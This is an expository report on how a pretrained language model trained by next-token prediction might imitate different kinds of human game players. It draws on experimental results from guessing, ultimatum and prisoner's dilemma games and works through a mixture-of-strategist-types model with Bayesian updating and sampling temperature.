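# Which human strategists a pretrained language model imitates

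## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing to assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now have these models play games. Some want to know how the models would behave as negotiators or trading agents, and others want cheap substitutes for human subjects. A common explanation for how the models play is that they imitate humans, but it does not specify which humans.

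The claim that a language model imitates humans predicts very little unless it specifies which humans and under what conditions. In a well-known guessing game, every player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A student playing for the first time in a laboratory might write 33. A game theorist asked by a colleague for the solution would write 0. A gambler in a novel might write 7 for luck. A model's training text can contain all of these people, so any of the three answers is consistent with imitating humans.

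A model's answer does not settle the question either. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, two early chat assistants, both wrote 50 in a three-player version of this game. They might have been imitating a person who picks the midpoint without thinking about the other players. But a model might also write 50 without imitating any particular player, because 50 often follows the words "between 0 and 100".

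### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) stress in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that models at this stage are trained only to predict the next token, not to answer questions well or write working code.

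The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Suppose one description of the guessing game occurs 100 times in the training text, and 70 writers continued it with the number 33 while the other 30 continued it with 22. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives 33 a probability of 0.7 and 22 a probability of 0.3, regardless of which number won the prize.

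A model that has had only this training is a base model. Developers usually then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training. They may continue the training on example dialogues (instruction tuning), shift the model towards answers that human raters prefer (preference training), or reward it for outcomes such as a solved problem (reinforcement learning). Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point out that nearly all the research that treats language models as proxies for human behavior uses post-trained models. This makes it harder to answer the present question of what a model learns from human text, because most of the published evidence of how models play comes from models that post-training has also changed.

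To produce a move, a separate procedure draws a token from the probabilities the model supplies. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. If the model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then T = 0.5 turns these into about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and as T approaches 0 the probability of the first move approaches 1. So a model that has learned to imitate several kinds of player can look like a single player who always makes the same move if the experimenter sets the temperature to zero.

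Behavioral cloning is the term in robotics and control for learning to act by predicting what a demonstrator did. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) apply the idea to language modeling in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and whoever wrote the text is the demonstrator. Under this reading, the standard pretraining objective is behavioral cloning with the logarithmic penalty. Two features of their set-up carry over to games. The learner sees what the demonstrator did but never sees a reward, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be any good, so a perfect clone of a losing player would also lose.

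Cloning also has a known weakness that could matter in long games. A small early departure from the demonstrator can take the learner into situations the demonstrations do not cover, where it imitates less well and departs further. Foster and colleagues suspect that when language models show this weakness, the cause is imperfect learning (the architecture, data and optimization) more than next-token prediction itself.

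### Best responses, equilibrium and depth of reasoning

A best response is the move that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Strategies may be mixed, meaning a player picks moves at random with fixed probabilities.

In the guessing game the only equilibrium is that everybody writes 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a short proof. Imagine an equilibrium in which somebody sometimes writes a positive number, and call the highest such number k. Two thirds of the average must then lie below k, so the player who writes k would have a better chance with something smaller, and the supposed equilibrium was not one. Another route starts from the top of the scale. Two thirds of the average can never exceed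 66.7, so a careful player never writes more than that. If everyone knows that everyone is careful, nothing above 44.4 makes sense, then nothing above 29.6, and so on down to 0. (With whole numbers only, Nagel notes, everybody writing 1 is an equilibrium too.)

Real players may stop after a few steps, and level-k reasoning is a model of where they stop. Level 0 plays naively. Level 1 best-responds to level 0, level 2 to level 1, and so on. Nagel takes 50 as the level-0 guess, either because it is the average of random guesses or because it stands out. Each further level multiplies by two thirds:

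- level 0: 50
- level 1: 50 × 2/3 ≈ 33
- level 2: 33.3 × 2/3 ≈ 22
- level 3: 22.2 × 2/3 ≈ 15

The guesses approach 0 as the level rises, so the equilibrium player is the limiting case. The arithmetic assumes a group large enough that a player's own guess barely moves the average. In a three-player game where the other two guess 50, the guess that hits the target exactly is about 28.6. The correction is small with Nagel's 15 to 18 subjects, but too large to ignore when experimenters give the game to two or three language models.

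A strategist type is a rule that gives the probability of each move, based on the game and its history, and that is characteristic of some group of people or characters. Examples are "always defect" and "copy whatever the other player did last". Level-k players are one family of strategist types. A mixture of types is several types that each produce some proportion of the observed play.

The distinction between normative and descriptive accounts also applies to all the evidence. A normative account states how people should play, according to a theory or social approval, while a descriptive account states how they do play. Game theorists have not always kept the two separate. Camerer (1997) opens *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* by asking whether game theory is meant to describe actual choices, and finds it remarkable how much work had been done without an answer.

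### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Selfish reasoning gives the same result if the players know they will meet exactly ten times. Both defect in the tenth round because there are no later rounds to affect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. If the players don't know when the game will end and the future matters enough to them, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, because the threat of retaliation deters defection. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium too,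 so the repeated game then has more than one.

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money, and the other player has no say. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest one. Nash equilibrium alone isn't enough to make this prediction, because it also allows other outcomes. For example, if the responder would refuse anything under half, the proposer's best offer is half, and this pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. Theorists exclude this equilibrium because a selfish responder would not carry out the threat to refuse a smaller offer.

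In a public goods game, each player in a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players. With four players and a pot that doubles, a player gets back half of each coin they contribute. The equilibrium for selfish players is therefore to contribute nothing, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

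A generous move in any of these four games is hard to interpret, because the player may have failed to work out the selfish move or may have worked it out and not wanted to make it. Economists attribute the second case to social preferences, which *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) describes as how people rank different allocations of material payoffs.

The 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed to isolate depth of reasoning, largely avoids this problem. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. This bonus doesn't reduce the other player's payoff, so a player has no reason to forgo it out of kindness. The obvious naive request is 20. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and the best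 response to 18 is 17.

No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player always wants to undercut the other or, against an 11, to go back up to 20. The symmetric equilibrium is mixed. Players ask for 15 and 16 with probability 25 percent each, 17 with 20 percent, 18 with 15 percent, 19 with 10 percent and 20 with 5 percent. Against this mix, asking for 20 earns 20 for certain. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus a 5 percent chance of 20 more, which also averages 20, as does every other request down to 15. Asking for 14 would average only 19.

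Every number in Arad and Rubinstein's game is the level-k request for some k, so a request of 14 formally counts as level 6. They warn that this is not evidence that anyone reasoned through six steps, and their subjects often described such low requests as guesses. The warning applies equally to machines, because a move identifies a strategist type only to the extent that other types would not have made it.

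### Measuring a match

Most studies let the model play and compare its moves with human ones. The simplest comparison is between the model's average move and the human average. A model that wrote 37 in every run would nearly match the mean of Nagel's first-round subjects, which was 36.73, even though a tenth of them wrote numbers above 67.

A stricter test compares whole distributions, often using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], where P(x) is the share of people who chose x and Q(x) is the model's probability of choosing it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when the model assigns zero probability to a move that some person made, as the model that always writes 37 would.

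The third method tests whether the model's probability for a move rises and falls with people's choices from one decision to the next, usually with the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. This measure ignores differences in level and scale, so predictions of 10, 20 and 30 percent correlate perfectly with human rates of 50, 70 and 90 percent.

Correlation suits a different kind of experiment, in which the model predicts a person's move instead of playing. Shapira and colleagues give the model the rules and the history of a game up to the point where a human had to decide. They then read off the probabilities of the decision words, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescale them to sum to one. They don't sample from the model, so temperature doesn't matter. Rescaling is misleading if the model gave much of its probability to other words, so they discard model pairs in which either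 member puts less than 80 percent of its probability, on average, on the decision words. In games of several rounds, each history occurs only once, so they correlate the model's probability for that history with a single yes-or-no decision. Even a predictor that gave every player's true probabilities would therefore have a correlation below 1.

A model can play a game's equilibrium strategy and still be bad at predicting how people play. In the guessing game, a model that always wrote 0 would be playing the equilibrium, but 0 would be a terrible forecast of what a room full of students would write.

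### Why learning from payoffs does not settle the question

One could object that all this is unnecessary because competent players reach equilibrium whoever they first imitated. Game theorists have made similar arguments, and the better ones rest on learning. In *Whither Game Theory?*, Fudenberg and Levine favor learning models as a way to improve the theory's predictions.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard definition of regret to language models. A player's regret after T rounds is the player's total loss minus the loss from the best single strategy in hindsight. If that strategy is always defecting, and it would have earned 50 more points over 100 rounds against the same moves by the opponent, the regret is 50. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero. When all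 the players in a repeated game learn this way, their long-run play approaches an equilibrium, though generally a weaker kind than a Nash equilibrium.

Every step of that argument requires a player who makes a move, gains or loses by it, and adjusts. Next-token training has no such feedback, because payoffs appear in it only as more text to predict. Training adjusts a base model's parameters to reduce its errors in predicting tokens, so a transcript in which a player loses money trains the model to reproduce the losing move as readily as a winning one.

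Imitation can still produce equilibrium play indirectly. The people who wrote the text may have learned from payoffs themselves, as chess masters have, and the text also includes textbooks that derive the answer 0, which the model can continue. A prompt that lists earlier rounds and their results may lead the model to continue as human learners did from such a record. Park and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will behave like a known no-regret algorithm if the humans who produced the data chose in a particular way and training met certain other conditions. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about which humans the model imitates, the question this report addresses. In their experiments, the models kept regret low in most settings, but GPT-4, a leading model at the time, failed to do so in some simple ones.

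In reinforcement learning during post-training, however, a payoff can change the parameters, so the learning argument partly applies if the rewarded task resembles the game.

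## How human strategists differ, and which of them leave written traces

In experiments, people play the same game differently. When Nagel asked 67 students to guess two thirds of the group's average guess, nobody chose 0 in the first round. Almost half chose a number from 30 to 37 or from 20 to 25, close to the level-1 and level-2 guesses. The best guess would have been about 25.

The same students chose much lower numbers within the hour. Nagel announced all the numbers after each round, and by the fourth round the median guess had fallen from around 30 to between 3 and 10, depending on the session. The students don't seem to have reasoned more deeply, because two steps of reasoning was the most common depth in every later round if we count from the previous round's average instead of from 50. So a model that imitates these students should mostly write numbers in the twenties and thirties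 when it sees only the rules, and much lower numbers when it also sees the results of three earlier rounds.

### The guessing game in different populations

Nagel's subjects were undergraduates with a few minutes to think. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared them with game theorists, other students, members of an internet newsgroup, and readers of the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Together these groups made about 8,500 guesses. The readers had a week or two to respond and could win prizes such as two plane tickets from London to New York.

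The analysis treats the guesses in each group as a mixture of guesses from different types of player. Levels 1, 2 and 3 each produce a bell-shaped cluster, equilibrium players produce a cluster near 0, and level-0 players' guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table gives the estimated percentage of each type.

| Group | Players | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
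| Laboratory undergraduates | 86 | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Students in class | 138 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| Students at home | 119 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 |
| Game theorists, economists and game theory students | 146 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 30 |
| Newspaper and magazine readers | 7,889 | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 |

(These figures come from the working paper, and the ones that Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2002) published in the journal version may differ.)

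The statistical procedure could have placed the clusters for levels 1 to 3 anywhere, but in most groups it placed them close to the theoretical values. For the newspaper and magazine readers, the centers were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, where the theory predicts 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The proportion of players at each level differed enormously between groups. The same few types of player therefore seem to exist in very different populations, as a mixture of strategist types requires.

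The equilibrium column somewhat overstates how many people chose the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues fixed the center of that cluster at 1 and its standard deviation at 5, so it also includes people who wrote 4 or 6. Only about 13 percent of the newspaper and magazine readers chose the equilibrium, while 20 to 40 percent did in the experiments with theorists. The working paper also suggests that more time leads more people to the equilibrium, but the student results barely support this. Students in Barcelona who had a week to answer reached it less often than similar students who had five minutes (7 percent against 14), although with groups this small the difference could be chance.

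Many people who can work out the equilibrium don't play it. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had followed the reasoning to the equilibrium. Of these readers, 29 submitted a higher number, mostly below 10. Nagel and colleagues think these readers expected others to reason less thoroughly. Another 21 readers had first tried the game on others, such as friends, relatives or school classes. About half of them chose a number from 12 to 17, the range that contained the winning number in all three contests, compared with 14 percent of *Spektrum* entrants overall. A theorist who writes 0 and a reader who writes 14 after testing the game on friends may both fully understand it, but the theorist relies on a normative account of the game and the reader on a descriptive one.

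### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein gave economics students at Tel Aviv University the 11–20 game, which pays a bonus for undercutting the other player by exactly one. The students had not studied game theory. The researchers also tried two variants. In the cycle version, a request of 20 also earns the bonus against a request of 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 pays a guaranteed 17 shekels, so further steps of reasoning don't reduce that amount. The table shows the percentage of students who chose each number, and the equilibrium that the basic and cycle versions share.

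| Choice | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Basic version (108 students) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle version (72 students) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Costless version (53 students) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

In the basic version, 74 percent of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with the 45 percent expected in equilibrium. The best request against these students was 17, which would have earned 17 shekels plus a 30 percent chance of another 20, or 23 on average. A player who used the equilibrium mix would have averaged about 20.3, hardly more than the 20 shekels available without any strategic thinking.

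The cycle version changes one rule and leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent. Arad and Rubinstein think the new rule made 20 look more attractive, so more players expected others to choose 20 and asked for 19 to undercut them. A model could therefore closely match the students in one version and be badly wrong about students from the same classes in the other.

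### Offers, rejections and repeated play

Nearly all the subjects in earlier experiments were university students. To find out how much this mattered, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the ultimatum game with foragers, herders and small farmers on several continents. The average offer in industrial societies is typically about 44 percent of the money. It was 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru and 58 percent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia.

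Responders differed too. The Machiguenga rejected only 1 of 21 offers, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30 percent. Hadza responders in Tanzania rejected 43 percent of the offers of 20 percent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. Neither selfishness nor a dislike of unfairly small offers would explain this, but Henrich and colleagues note that accepting a large gift in these societies creates an obligation to repay it whenever the giver chooses.

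The researchers' general interpretation is that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled, then did what was appropriate there. The Orma of Kenya, for example, named the public goods game after *harambee*, their word for village collections for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money. The Machiguenga, who cooperate little outside the family, contributed 22 percent. The samples are small, and the link to daily life is an interpretation made after the fact. However, two measures of a society's economy (how much people gain from working together and how much they rely on markets) accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average ultimatum offers. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not help predict offers.

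The repeated prisoner's dilemma allows far more strategies than a one-shot game, because a strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. But three simple rules account for most of the play in the laboratory experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed in 2018: always defect; tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move; and grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robots, notes that a significant proportion of subjects always defect even when the game is likely enough to continue for grim to be an equilibrium. Theorists admire win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly, but few subjects use it.

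Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate in every round, and so will two grim players. Only a defection would reveal which rule they follow. The transcript of a game without defections therefore gives a model little information about what each player would have done if the other had defected.

### Do experts play the equilibrium?

Arad and Rubinstein suggest that people such as chess masters might reason more deeply than the students in their experiment. Economists have tested chess players on the centipede game, in which two players alternate, each choosing to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn should take at the first opportunity. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2009 that chess players came close to this equilibrium, but Levitt, List and Sadoff reported in 2011 that the chess players they tested did not.

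A player can reason backwards correctly and still pass. Suppose the first player can take 4 coins now. If she passes, the second player can take and leave her 2, but if he passes as well, she can take 16. Passing earns her more on average than taking if the chance that he passes is above one in seven. A grandmaster who expects an ordinary opponent may therefore have good reason to pass, just as many *Spektrum* readers understood the equilibrium and wrote a higher number. To make "plays like a chess expert" a well-defined strategist type, we have to specify whom the expert expects to face.

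### Players, subjects, authors and characters

Most people who play games write nothing about them. Anthropologists and economists, rather than the hunters themselves, published the offers that Lamelara whale hunters made in the ultimatum game. A model learns to predict the words of the writer, who is often not the person who made the move.

Transcripts of play are the written traces closest to what strategists did. Chess and the board game Diplomacy have left many of them, because players keep and share records of whole games. Laboratory games leave far fewer. Nagel's 1995 article charts her subjects' choices and refers readers to an earlier discussion paper or to Nagel herself for the raw data. The main results table in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* has one row for 7,889 newspaper and magazine readers and one for 86 laboratory students. The number of people who played a certain way is therefore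 a poor guide to how much text about them a model will read.

A research report describes subjects' moves in the researcher's words. Arad and Rubinstein print the equilibrium percentages directly above their students' percentages. A model trained on such a table has to learn both rows and which label belongs to each. Similarly, a report on the guessing game might continue "the average choice was" with 37, and would continue "the only equilibrium is" with 0. The same researcher wrote both numbers, and she would choose neither as a player.

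Many experiments give a model only the rules of a game and ask for a move, and it is less clear what a model should learn to do in that case. Arad and Rubinstein reprint the forms they handed out in class. Each form ends by asking the student for a number, and in the article a heading always follows, because the students' answers are elsewhere. Even a model that had memorized the article would not have seen a student answer the question. It would have to infer a likely answer from the table of results, the discussion of equilibrium or other texts.

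Written sources sometimes include subjects' own words. Nagel and colleagues print a letter from an eighth-grade mathematics class in Göttingen that entered the *Spektrum* contest. About half the class wanted to send in their favorite numbers. One pupil pointed out that nothing above 66 2/3 could win, another proposed multiplying 33 1/3 by two thirds twice, and others saw that the multiplication could be repeated forever. The class eventually submitted 0.0228623, but the winning number was 14.7. A model trained on this letter would learn how several types of strategist talk.

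People who explain their moves may not play differently from those who don't. In the *Expansión* contest, entrants who added a comment chose 25.2 on average, and those who added none chose 25.5. But researchers print only a few of the comments they receive, and they have reason to prefer the interesting ones.

A textbook solution describes what a hypothetical rational player would do, often on the same page as a report of what some students did. None of Nagel's 67 subjects chose 0, the equilibrium, in the first round, yet a page that mentions their average once and the equilibrium once gives the two answers equal space. Popular articles also combine the two. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, on the chess news site ChessBase, covers a guessing game for the site's readers and explains why the game has only one rational solution. Likewise, a strategy such as win-stay-lose-shift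 can be common in writing about the prisoner's dilemma even if few players use it.

Some of the strategists in written text are fictional. A novelist decides both what a character does and whether it works, so a reckless bluff may succeed because the plot requires it. Real games sometimes include fiction too, as when *Spektrum* introduced its contest with a fairy tale about a country where the most beautiful person is the one whose hair is two thirds of the average length. Fiction may also contain little deep strategic reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein cite the literary scholar Lisa Zunshine, who argues that literature rarely contains sentences with more layers than "I know that you think that he wants you to believe" ... They add that a player can reach level 3 without thinking in such sentences, by working out one level's move at a time.

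### The weights of the mixture

Predicting a model's play from its training text requires knowing how much of that text comes from each of these sources. Nobody appears to have published such a count for game-related text, even for open pretraining corpora.

Researchers could start by searching an open corpus for "two thirds of the average", but they would then have to classify each nearby number as a player's move, a reported average, a derived solution or a line of dialogue. They would also have to adjust the count for duplicated pages and for texts that the developers filtered out or repeated during training.

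Until someone does this, the human percentages can't be used to forecast what a model will do. Of the readers who entered three newspaper and magazine contests in 1997, 27 percent played near the equilibrium, but the proportion in text could be very different. It is probably higher, because textbooks repeat the same solution while experimental averages vary from one group to the next, though this is a guess and the size of the difference is unknown.

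## What cloning a mixture of players implies mathematically

Nobody knows the real weights of the mixture, but we can choose hypothetical weights and calculate how a perfect clone of that mixture would play. Such a clone can look erratic from one game to the next while playing consistently within each game. It can also play badly even if everyone it learned from played sensibly.

### From predicting tokens to copying a population

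Suppose that writers continue a certain text with the move x in a proportion P(x) of cases, and that a model gives this move the probability Q(x). The model's average penalty is −Σ P(x) log Q(x), which splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Training can't change the first part, which depends only on how much the writers vary. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when Q(x) equals P(x) for every move. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' proportions.

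In the earlier example of 70 writers who chose 33 and 30 who chose 22, the average penalty (with natural logarithms) is 0.61 if the model's probabilities match those proportions. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives each number a probability of one half, and to 0.76 if it gives 33 a probability of 0.9. The penalty would be infinite if the model gave 33 all the probability, because it would then rule out the number that 30 of the writers chose.

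The same reasoning applies to whole games. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it, so the logarithmic penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole transcript. Minimizing the total penalty therefore means choosing the model that makes the complete transcripts most probable. Foster and colleagues show that, in general, behavioral cloning with the logarithmic penalty is maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's distribution over complete records of play. In the ideal case, a clone given the text of five rounds of a game assigns each possible sixth move the probability that it follows that text in the corpus.

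### The mixture formula

Transcripts rarely state what type of strategist made the moves. Let z stand for the type, "history" for the moves so far, and "prompt" for everything else in the model's context, such as the rules and any description of the players. By the law of total probability, the chance of a move is the average of its chances under each type, weighted by how probable each type is:

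p(move | history, prompt) = Σ_z p(move | history, z) × p(z | history, prompt)

The first factor leaves out the prompt because, once we know the type and the game, the rest of the prompt makes no difference. The second factor is the posterior over types. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula for dialogue, replacing the type with the speaker's unrecorded state, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

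If every writer in the corpus can count as a separate type, some set of types will fit any play, so the formula is close to an identity. It makes predictions only if a few types, specified in advance, account for most of the play.

Bayes' rule gives the second factor. The probability of a type is proportional to its weight under the prompt, multiplied by the probability that this type would have made each of the player's moves so far:

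p(z | history, prompt) ∝ p(z | prompt) × p(move 1 | z) × p(move 2 | history before move 2, z) × …

The prompt sets the starting weights and every later move by the player revises them. The opponent's moves have a different role. A defection by the opponent does not in itself make any type more probable, but it creates a situation in which tit-for-tat and always cooperate act differently, so that the player's next move reveals more. (This assumes that all types met the same kinds of opponent. If cooperative people in the corpus mostly played each other, a cooperative opponent would also be evidence about the player.)

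### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the transcripts of a repeated prisoner's dilemma come from three types of player. Half the players use tit-for-tat, 30 percent always defect and 20 percent always cooperate. Every player makes the opposite of the intended move by mistake 5 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of each type that cooperates.

| Type | Share of players | Round 1 | Round 2, if the opponent cooperated | Round 2, if the opponent defected |
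|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Always defect | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

A clone whose prompt contains only the rules cooperates in round one with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.68. Its first move then becomes part of the text from which it predicts the second. If it cooperated, each type's new weight is that type's term in the sum divided by 0.68. Tit-for-tat's term is 0.475, so its weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.70.

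| Type | Weight before round 1 | After the clone cooperates | After the clone defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50 | 69.9 | 7.8 |
| Always defect | 30 | 2.2 | 89.1 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 27.9 | 3.1 |

Now suppose the opponent defected in round one. If the clone cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 0.699 × 0.05 + 0.022 × 0.05 + 0.279 × 0.95, or about 30 percent. If it defected, the probability that it cooperates next is only about 8 percent. The opponent and its record are the same in both cases, and only the clone's own earlier move differs.

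Over many games, the cooperation rate in the two cases averages 0.68 × 0.301 + 0.32 × 0.078 = 0.23. This is the same as the rate in the population, 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. A researcher who looked only at average cooperation in each round would find a perfect match with the human players and miss that some runs keep cooperating while others hardly ever do.

A different prompt changes the starting weights. Suppose the text introduces the game as an exercise in a game theory seminar, and in such texts 10 percent of players play tit-for-tat, 85 percent always defect and 5 percent always cooperate. Cooperation in round one then falls from 68 to 18.5 percent, although each type plays as before.

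The clone's own moves can outweigh the seminar framing. If it cooperates in the seminar's first round and the opponent defects, it cooperates in round two with a probability of 28 percent, close to the 30 percent under the original prompt. The framing reduced the odds of tit-for-tat against always defect by a factor of about 14, but one cooperative move raises them by a factor of 19, because a tit-for-tat player opens with cooperation 95 percent of the time and a constant defector 5 percent. Across all runs, the framing still matters in round two because the clone opens most seminar games with a defection. After a defection by the opponent, its average cooperation rate is 9.5 percent, compared with 23 percent under the original prompt.

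### Sampling temperature

All these figures are for sampling at temperature 1. First-round cooperation under the original prompt rises from 68 to 82 percent at temperature 0.5, and to 100 percent at temperature 0.

The clone then plays pure tit-for-tat, without even the occasional slip. It opens with cooperation, which brings the weight of tit-for-tat to 70 percent. From then on, tit-for-tat has a probability of at least 66 percent (0.95 × 0.70) of producing its characteristic move, so that move wins. Each time the clone makes it, the weight of tit-for-tat rises or stays the same, since no other type makes this move more often. Players who always defect or always cooperate make up half the population but never appear. (The removal of individual slips is also one proposed explanation for chess models that outplay the people whose games they learned from.)

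The same argument shows that, with the seminar prompt, a clone at temperature zero always defects. At this temperature, a small change in the starting weights can switch the clone from one player to the other. The clone is more likely to cooperate than defect on its first move as long as constant defectors have less than half the starting weight. If rewording the prompt raises their weight from 49 to 51 percent, first-round cooperation at temperature 1 falls from 50.9 to 49.1 percent, a difference that few experiments could detect. At temperature zero, it falls from 100 percent to zero.

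### Examples in the prompt

A trained network might not revise its probabilities in this way, even approximately. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where it should. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

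"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" proposes a theory in which each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs how its tokens follow one another, as a strategist type governs moves. To predict the next token well, the model must infer the concept from the text so far, and it does the same when given a prompt with examples. Its prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt. With enough examples, nearly all the weight goes to the concept they share.

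The prompt looks odd because it follows a person's nationality with another person's name, where a biography would give the first person's occupation. Xie and colleagues prove that the examples still select the right concept if each one carries enough information to outweigh the unfamiliar format. The measure of information is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the tokens of an example.

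In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition determines which game records would reveal a player's type. After the opponent cooperates, a tit-for-tat player's next move provides about 2.6 units of evidence (again in natural logarithms) against always defect, but none against always cooperate. A hundred rounds of mutual cooperation in the prompt would therefore leave the relative weights of tit-for-tat and always cooperate unchanged. A table of moves could also hide a difference that a few ordinary sentences would reveal, if the corpus never uses the table's format.

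Xie and colleagues tested the theory on a small artificial dataset made from a mixture of concepts. After training on this dataset, both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned from examples in the prompt. They did better with more examples and with longer ones, and this ability depended on the training documents having hidden concepts. But larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones that predicted the training data equally well. A theory based only on the training distribution does not explain this difference. Performance also depended on the order of the examples.

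Large language models may depart further from Bayes' rule. Suppose a Bayesian predictor draws the next item in a series from its own probabilities, adds it to the series and predicts again. If the order of the items carries no information, its probabilities may change after any one draw but must stay the same on average. *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of how to obtain prior probabilities from language models, cites evidence that these models violate this condition. The mixture formula can still give the right direction of a change, such as less cooperation after the model's own defection, but we shouldn't expect a real model to match the figures of 30 and 8 percent even if the weights were known.

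### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomize in a game of several rounds in two ways. The player can pick a complete plan at random at the start and follow it to the end, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Or the player can make a new random choice at each decision, with probabilities that depend on the history, which they call a behavior strategy. A human population resembles a mixed strategy, because one person with one rule plays each game from start to finish. A language model plays a behavior strategy, because it samples each move separately.

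Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the difference between mixed and behavior strategies doesn't matter if the player has perfect recall, meaning that they remember all their own earlier moves and everything they knew when they made them. For every mixed strategy, there is then a behavior strategy that leads to each possible course of the game with the same probability, whatever the opponents do.

Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, build this behavior strategy from the weights of complete plans. At each decision, they add up the weights of all plans that could have led there. The probability of a move is the share of this total that belongs to plans prescribing that move. This is the mixture formula with complete plans in place of types. When we multiply these shares along a whole game, the numerator of each cancels the denominator of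 the next, leaving the original weight of all plans that would have produced that game.

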